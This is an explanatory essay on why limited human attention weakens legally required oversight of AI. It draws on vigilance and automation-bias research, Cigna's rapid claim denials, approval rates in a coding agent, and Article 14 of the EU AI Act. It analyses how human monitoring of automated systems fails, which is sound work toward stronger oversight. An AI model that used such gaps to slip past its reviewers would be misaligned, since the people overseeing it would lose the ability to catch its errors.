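# Limited human attention and legal requirements for human oversight of AI

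## Why the volume and speed of automated decisions strain human review

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, monitors or reviews a system's individual outputs and has the power to reject them or stop the system. An override is the overseer's decision to depart from what the system recommends or has decided. Many laws allow automated systems to make or shape serious decisions, such as whether an insurer pays for a treatment, provided that a person oversees the system. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it treats as high-risk. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for government use of AI in the United States, in both White House policy and state legislation.

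Legal requirements for human oversight assume that the overseer has enough attention to give. That is often doubtful, because a machine can make decisions faster than a person can read them, and organisations frequently buy the machine to avoid paying for that reading. People who watch a reliable machine also tend to stop checking it, but even overseers who never got tired or bored could not keep up with a machine that decides faster than they can read.

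### Attention as the scarce resource

The economist Herbert Simon set out the underlying argument in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The blog Conversable Economist (2015), which reprints the passage, also highlights the corollary that most of the cost of information falls on whoever has to read it. Simon suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them.

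Simon therefore argued that a new computer or office in an organisation reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it puts out. A computer that prints extra reports for managers fails this test. In another passage, reproduced in the commentary *Information and Attention*, Simon told designers to start by asking how much information a system would keep away from other people. A system can keep information away from them by storing what they would otherwise receive, or by filtering it into something quicker to read.

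Simon had managers and their reports in mind, but his test raises a problem for automated decisions that a person has to check. Suppose a benefits office buys a system that reads each application and recommends a decision. If officials accept the recommendation without opening the application, the system has saved nearly all of their attention. If they read the application as carefully as before, it has saved none, and they have to read the recommendation as well. The system could instead point officials to the page that matters, but they would then depend on its choice of page, which may be wrong.

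### Approval, monitoring and review after a complaint

Human oversight can mean approval, where no decision takes effect until the overseer accepts it. It can also mean monitoring, where the system acts by itself while the overseer watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Or an organisation may let every decision take effect and have a person review one only when somebody complains.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition of oversight than ordinary usage, which counts a required sign-off as oversight. Under this definition, a person who must approve every output is part of the process, while an overseer stands outside it and can correct what it produces. Approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight. The distinction is useful when the number of sign-offs gets large.

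Volume limits how many decisions a person can approve, because each one adds the same amount of reading. One person can monitor many decisions without reading each one, but speed limits monitoring because the overseer must understand a problem before the harm is done. Review after a complaint takes the least reviewer time, because the people affected look for the mistakes. However, it misses mistakes they don't recognise and those in their favour, which they are unlikely to report.

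A hypothetical system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 100 of them (1%) wrong. One overseer working eight hours would have 2.9 seconds for each decision. If a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take 833 hours a day, which would require about 104 overseers. Even at a tenth of the volume, a single overseer would have only 29 seconds per decision.

Suppose the overseer takes five minutes over each case and lets the rest go. That makes 96 cases a day, containing on average about one of the 100 errors, and none on more than a third of days. Even this generously assumes that the overseer recognises every error in those cases. If the overseer instead monitors the system, decisions come at an even pace through the working day, and it takes five minutes to realise that something is wrong, another 104 decisions will have gone out by then. That may be tolerable for payments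 that the office can correct next week, but much less so for anything irreversible. Stopping the system also helps only if a fault repeats, not if the 100 errors are scattered and unrelated.

### Review times and approval rates in practice

Human reviewers sometimes spend only seconds on each decision. Insurance laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, handled these reviews. A Cigna algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient files. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000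 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 in two months, which at that average is about 40 hours of work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that doctors did not reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews came after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

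These doctors were probably not struggling to keep up, because the system kept the files away from them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built it, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors. By Simon's test the design succeeded, since it spared the doctors' attention. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared, and Spatola argues that productivity targets are among the pressures that turn scrutiny into routine acceptance.

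Complaints did little to make up for this. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor rejected the appeal, and he won only when an outside reviewer read his medical record, seven months after the test. If 5% of the people wronged in the invented example complained, five of the day's 100 errors would return to a reviewer.

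AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, make decisions quickly as well as in large numbers. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve each action, which could mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. A stronger hint of inattention is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, although people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

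An experiment in the same publication provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which is a reason for some caution. Still, real users would have to block far more of these commands than the testers did for approval at this pace to look like a dependable safeguard.

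Many people who use the agent heavily stop approving individual actions and monitor it instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. It may be, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions users failed to notice, and 17% of the interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have longer stretches of work to monitor, as the longest turns (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

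### Sampling, and sorting by risk

An organisation with too many automated decisions to review them all can have its overseers read a random sample, or sort cases by risk and spend their time on the riskiest.

Sampling is easy to organise. In the field study by Faas and colleagues, eight tutors on a university statistics course each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, over three months. The tutors found the workload mostly tolerable but repetitive, and they doubted that their comments changed anything. Sampling works well for measuring how often a system makes errors. In the invented example, reading 96 cases a day for 20 days would turn up about 19 errors, enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. An agency would want to know this when deciding whether to keep the system, but reviewing the sample would not help the other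 1,980 or so people who got a wrong decision in those 20 days.

Overseers could see more of the errors if the decisions were first sorted by risk. Suppose a second program flags 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions as risky, and 90 of the 100 errors are among them. An overseer who reads 96 flagged cases a day would see eight or nine errors, compared with one under random sampling, and ten or eleven overseers could read all the flagged cases.

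The best evidence that something like this can work comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where the usual practice is double reading, meaning that two radiologists examine each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to double reading without AI or to a procedure in which an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the scores and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on the suspicious areas.

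*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial, reported 44.3% fewer readings with AI. It did not measure the time saved. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, presents the trial's successive analyses side by side and gives the detection rates for the full population.

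| Outcome | With AI sorting | Double reading without AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists (interim) | 46,345 | 83,231 | Lång and colleagues |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (interim) | 6.1 | 5.1 | Lång and colleagues |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (full trial) | 6.4 | 5.0 | Sánchez |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% | Gommers and colleagues |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | Gommers and colleagues |
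| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Gommers and colleagues |

The main worry about dropping the second reader was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. The trial showed that these cancers did not become materially more common, but not that they became rarer, because the difference could easily be due to chance. As Sánchez notes, the trial also did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

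This is a strong result, but two features of the trial make it hard to apply to other decisions, such as those on benefit claims. First, at least one radiologist still read every examination, and the AI system was used to decide which ones got a second reading. Of the 244 cancers in the AI group at the interim stage, 36 were in examinations with scores of 9 or below, and a system that sent only the top scores to a person would have missed them. Second, researchers could count the missed cancers, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time and is recorded in a registry. A wrongly refused claim may never be discovered or recorded as an error.

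The weak point of this approach is the errors that the sorter doesn't flag. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the AI product from the Swedish trial on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. About a tenth of the examinations got the top score. That tenth contained 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening with the older version, and 94% with the newer one. It contained only 45% of the interval cancers, and the newer version did no better on these. Some of the interval cancers were probably not visible on the earlier image, so not all of them should count as the sorter's errors.

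In the coding experiment, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, and let 116 through. The testers blocked only six of those 116, so a person reviewing at that pace behind the automated check would have added very little.

The only way to find out what a sorter misses is to have someone read cases it has cleared. In the invented example, the sorter clears 9,000 decisions a day, including ten errors. An overseer who read 96 of them each day would come across an error about once every nine working days.

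## How attention fails when people monitor reliable machines

An overseer who comes across one error every nine working days is looking for a rare signal, which people are bad at detecting. Part of the problem is what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, a decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. The US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* traces the research to British airmen in the Second World War, who watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched.

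The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In the clock experiment he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in regular steps, and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Later researchers found the same decline in many other tasks, and at least half of it often came in the first 15 minutes. People miss more signals when signals are rarer and when the harmless events around them come faster. A system that makes thousands of mostly correct decisions a day creates both conditions.

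*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes some remedies that Mackworth also tried. A half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong. Since the 1960s many have used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell a signal from the background (sensitivity) from how sure the person must be before reporting one (the criterion). In many experiments sensitivity held steady and people became more reluctant to report, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. People may also stop looking for a while because they glance away or start daydreaming. According to the 2025 review, this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter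 criterion, since someone who isn't looking reports fewer real signals and fewer false ones.

The right remedy depends on why oversight fails. A break should help an overseer who has stopped looking, but probably not one who sees something odd and decides it isn't worth raising. The testers in Anthropic's coding experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, and either problem could explain the decline.

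Mackworth's task is also a poor match for some kinds of human oversight. His signals were brief, whereas a benefits file stays open until the official closes it. In several long experiments where people watched many sources at once, performance declined little or not at all over time, although people still missed many signals. The findings probably apply better to someone watching a live system than to someone working through a queue of cases.

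### Automation complacency

Mackworth's participants had no machine helping them and nothing else to do. Overseers usually know that their system is nearly always right, and they often have other work. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this situation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They describe automation complacency as monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures.

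Parasuraman ran one of the main experiments in 1993 with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. In a simple flight simulation, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. Participants whose only task was to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of them.

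The people who had nothing to do except watch the gauges did best, which suggests that those with three tasks missed more because they had moved their attention to the two that needed them. If boredom had caused the misses, the people who only watched the gauges should have done worst. The system with changing reliability presumably kept more of the three-task group's attention because they could never assume that it worked.

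Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices. An overseer with no other duties could still miss failures, because a full shift is much longer than these sessions and would give Mackworth's decline time to set in. But an employer who gives overseers other work to fill the quiet periods recreates the condition in which people caught a third of the failures.

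### Automation bias

Complacency concerns how closely people watch a system, whereas automation bias means basing a decision on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Automation bias can lead to omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, or commission errors, where a person follows the system's wrong advice even though contrary evidence is available.

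In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and some without. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the instruments that students could check it against were always right. When the aid failed to announce events, students using it missed 41% of them, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

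An earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues is in some ways more worrying because it tested professional airline pilots rather than students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. During a simulated flight, an alert reported an engine fire while the other engine indicators stayed normal. Every pilot who got the false alert shut down the engine. Yet the pilots said in a questionnaire that an alert alone would not be enough to establish a fire. Many also remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator never showed. Overseers may therefore honestly but wrongly report that they checked the evidence.

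Experiments from Manzey's laboratory suggest that making people open the evidence before they decide wouldn't always fix this. Participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They could verify a diagnosis by calling up the relevant readings, and the software logged which ones they opened. Some people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not opened enough readings to discover the mistake. Others accepted it even though they had opened all the readings they needed and the contradiction was on the screen.

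Parasuraman and Manzey describe this as looking but not seeing. They compare participants, who looked at the information without attending to it, to a driver who looks straight at a motorcycle and pulls out in front of it. Another explanation is that participants noticed the contradiction but discounted it because they trusted the aid more. A log of opened readings can't distinguish between these explanations. Similarly, a log of opened files would have shown that Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening files, but it can't show whether an official who opened a claimant's file took anything from it.

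### Why uneventful use makes things worse

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap, with attention at the centre of both, and their integrated model sets out how the problem develops. Three groups of factors affect how much attention a person gives to checking:

- the system, including how reliable it is and how consistently
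- the person, including their general attitude to technology and confidence in their own ability
- the situation, including workload and competing tasks

People check a system less when it is reliable, when they trust it and when their workload is heavy. They then know less about what is happening. This does no harm while the system works, so their lack of checking becomes apparent only when it fails.

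The model also has two feedback loops. Each uneventful day encourages the user not to check, because skipping the check saved effort and had no bad consequences. In the model, this leads over time to "learned carelessness". Experiencing a failure makes the user check more, but better systems fail less often. An organisation can't detect the problem from ordinary results. In the previous section's invented example, an overseer who accepted every decision unread would be right 99% of the time.

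Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators supervise automated systems, objected to the idea of complacency. Someone who monitors a very reliable system should check it rarely, because checking takes time from things more likely to need attention. Anyone who checks only occasionally will miss some failures, even if they divide their attention sensibly, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to specify how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

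The objection is strong. In the invented example, someone who reads carefully for a full day finds about one error, and an office could reasonably refuse to spend that much time on small payments. Much of the early work, including the 1993 experiment, measured missed failures but did not set such a standard.

Parasuraman and Manzey cite experiments that compared how much people checked with how much they needed to check. In 2008, Manzey and colleagues had 24 people use a life-support simulator, and worked out in advance which readings a person needed to open to verify each of the automated aid's diagnoses. Participants opened fewer than they needed to, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked particularly little. This shows that people check too little by a standard that doesn't depend on whether they missed anything.

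I don't think it fully disposes of Moray's point, however, because it assumes that every diagnosis deserved complete verification.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how much harm an error does and who suffers it. A benefits office and a claimant may disagree about how much checking is rational, because the office pays for the extra check while the claimant is harmed by a mistake.

### What reduced the errors, and what did not

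In the 2008 study, participants who encountered wrong diagnoses while learning to use the aid later verified its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. Similarly, *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practise with frequent signals later detect more of them, even once the signals become rare. An agency could copy this by planting known errors in an overseer's queue.

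Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that accountability also helped. Students made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not if they expected to answer for other parts of the job. A scorecard that counts cases cleared, like Cigna's, makes reviewers accountable for speed.

Another remedy is to show how confident the system is in each output. In a flight-simulator study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots used an aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Those who saw its confidence change from moment to moment were better at recognising when to abandon its advice. This works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

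Simple practice did not remove complacency. Adding a second crew member didn't help either. In an experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, possibly because each person left some of the checking to the other. Requiring a second signature may therefore not fix weak oversight.

In the experiment with pairs, training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but left omission errors as common as before. A plausible explanation is that people who have been warned can question a wrong recommendation, but have nothing to question when an alert is missing. This result is less bleak than the abstract of the review, where Parasuraman and Manzey write that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. It still suggests that making overseers aware of the bias, as the EU AI Act sets out to do, has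 limits.

### Experiments with current AI

Most of these experiments used cockpit-style aids that monitored gauges. Current AI systems more often give advice in fluent prose, on questions where the user can't simply look up the right answer. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan with such advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

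Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases was about 62%. These physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the result. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT.

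The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to flawed AI advice. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. There was also no group working without AI, so the trial can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Experience gives some protection. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The initial run of correct suggestions fits the idea of learned carelessness, but every reader saw that run,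 so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

A 2023 study from Peking University Third Hospital had a more favourable overall result, though it tested an image classifier, not a language model. Forty clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament injuries on the same 200 MRI scans with and without the AI's help, two weeks apart and in random order. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it, while the AI alone was right about 91% of the time. The AI corrected the clinicians 833 times and misled them 132 times. Those 132 cases made up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made when using the AI.

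When the AI was wrong about a scan that the clinician had judged correctly without it, the clinician switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. That is far less than Skitka's 65%, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The clinicians saw the AI's confidence in each diagnosis and had looked at examples of its mistakes beforehand, which are protections that worked in the older research. Even so, all 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

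This study also recorded time per scan, a rough measure of attention. Orthopaedic clinicians without sports-medicine training took 16.1 seconds per scan without the AI and 8.9 seconds with it. The sports-medicine experts' times hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.4 seconds. The less specialised group also became much more accurate with the AI, so their faster reading was not only a result of taking less care. Most recent experiments don't provide even this much information about what participants looked at. They show that people follow wrong advice, but not whether people failed to check it or checked it and trusted the machine anyway.

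Some results show little automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in only 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy followed it even less often. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. However, participants had to make their own identification before they saw the AI's, so they had already given the case some attention. An overseer who starts from the AI's recommendation may skip that step. Asking overseers for an independent answer first might therefore reduce automation bias, but it would take up most of the time the system was meant to save.

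Real clinics may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment before a consultation. A statistical classifier could barely tell their notes from those of physicians without it, which the researchers take as evidence against direct copying. This is somewhat reassuring, but physicians who ignored the chatbot would produce the same result. The comparison also doesn't show how physicians who received the assessment would have handled a serious error in it.

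The effort of disagreeing seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-generated suggestions. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. The effect of time pressure is less clear than the integrated model predicts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites one study in which people relied on automation more when short of time, and another in which they relied on it less.

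If people can't reliably resist bad advice, a designer could withhold the advice most likely to mislead them. The Peking University researchers found a middle range of AI outputs where the system was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Using a simulation on data from the same experiment, they estimated that hiding the diagnoses in that range would have cut the misleading cases by 41.7%. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) explored a similar approach in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using a second model to decide which predictions to hold back. Clinicians would have to read those cases unaided, so the AI would save them less time.

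## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Several remedies from the experiments, such as practising with known errors and forming an independent view, take staff time. An organisation that bought a system to save that time has little reason to adopt them unless a law requires it. The main European provision on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, which follows an older and simpler rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

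### The older rule on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented or the decision is necessary for a contract.

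The ban in Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply if a person takes part. It is unclear how much that person has to do. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that outsiders can rarely prove that a person made the decision. A company might therefore hope to avoid the ban by having someone sign off on the system's output.

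In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. SCHUFA calculated the score, and the lender decided whether to grant the loan. The court's test for an automated decision under the GDPR was whether the score decisively determined the lender's decision, even if someone at the lender had the power to decide differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its human oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

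In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. As of early December 2026, Article 22 remains unamended. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council agreed its position on the whole GDPR package in October. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has also agreed its position, which is expected in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

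### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. If a benefits office buys software to assess claims, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

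The current text of Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Overseers are therefore supposed to catch failures that other safeguards miss, which will often be rare and so hard to detect. The paragraph also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Given the evidence on automation bias, a regulator could argue that staff will foreseeably accept recommendations without reading them, even if the provider meant them only as advice.

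Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a warning that appears beside uncertain outputs, and the deployer could limit each official to 60 cases a day.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

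- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

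The paragraph lists abilities but does not specify how often overseers must use them successfully. An official who can override any decision has that ability even if they never read one. A stop button also does little to address scattered errors.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

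How much the second check adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would accept 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, 4% would get past both, but if the second reviewer simply followed the first, 20% would. In the flight-simulator experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce automation bias, but those pairs worked together, so separate checks could still help. Recital 73 of the Act, which explains the rule, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that a log of both verifications could be sufficient. It does not require the deployer to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second. Both reviewers also start from the same match, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

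### No caseload limit and no minimum review time

Under Article 26(2), the deployer's main duty on human oversight is to assign the work to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An overseer whose manager discourages overriding the AI system arguably lacks that authority, even if it is in their job description.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many cases an overseer can have or sets a minimum time for reviewing one. They also don't specify what share of errors overseers must catch, or explicitly require anyone to test the oversight arrangement with real overseers. As adopted in 2024, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

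The general wording could still support such demands. A court could reasonably find that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at 2.9 seconds per decision, the pace in the invented benefits office. The requirement for measures "commensurate with the risks" could justify a longer review before stopping someone's benefits than before approving a small payment, and "necessary support" could include enough time for the review.

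A provider would argue that it need only do what is "appropriate and proportionate", and that it doesn't decide how many staff the deployer employs. It could recommend a maximum caseload under paragraph 3, but this would mean telling customers that its product saves less labour than they hoped. Reviews of a second or two probably fall short of Article 14, but its wording does little to help an office decide whether two minutes is enough or ten are needed.

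Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider can't comply with the duty on automation bias merely by telling overseers that the bias exists. They think the provider should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. They see a considerable risk that providers will only give a notice.

### Who controls the causes of automation bias

A notice would probably achieve little. Even the training in the experiment with pairs did nothing about omission errors.

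Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the Act assigns the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest, including how many cases each overseer gets and what their managers reward. Yet only Article 14, which sets duties for providers, mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this to EU product-safety law, which focuses on the manufacturer and was the model for much of the Act.

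They think a court could interpret Article 26(2) as giving deployers a similar duty, since what counts as "necessary" training and support should depend on the risks that Article 14 identifies. This is plausible, but a duty that covered only awareness would not fully solve the problem. It would not require deployers to hire more overseers, for example, which could reduce automation bias without making any of them more aware of it.

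The Act also mentions only the risk that overseers will trust a system too much. People sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems that encourage overseers to reject outputs too often, which would harm deployers and the people affected. The participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* were already more prone to rejecting good advice than to following bad advice, so encouraging them to be more suspicious might well have made their decisions worse.

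Article 14 may not apply to some systems. A provider can decide for itself that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that such a system may still influence people through automation bias. No authority has to approve the provider's decision before the system goes on the market.

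Even where the duty clearly applies, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, such as the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps would reveal one-second approvals but, like the logs in Manzey's experiments, can't show whether an overseer took in the evidence.

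People also sometimes disagree about what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system's provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's threshold. This makes it hard to define a legal minimum rate for detecting unfair outputs. Defining one would be easier for factual errors, such as a benefits system misreading an applicant's income.

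Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to fill the gap. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standard on human oversight should refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with the evidence. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be best, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system. A cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

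A checklist would show whether the working conditions looked right, but not whether overseers caught errors. A basic test may also be cheaper than Laux and Ruschemeier fear. An office could plant 50 known errors among ordinary cases, which would usually be enough to distinguish overseers who catch a third of errors from those who catch two-thirds.

### How Spain's regulator applies the article

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends something similar in a non-binding guideline. The provider would build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the deployer would use it before launch and in training to check whether overseers notice. In one of the agency's examples, an automated system proposes a grant that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the mistake and enter the right amount. AESIA also recommends assessing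 what people learn in training, so its guideline goes well beyond a notice about automation bias.

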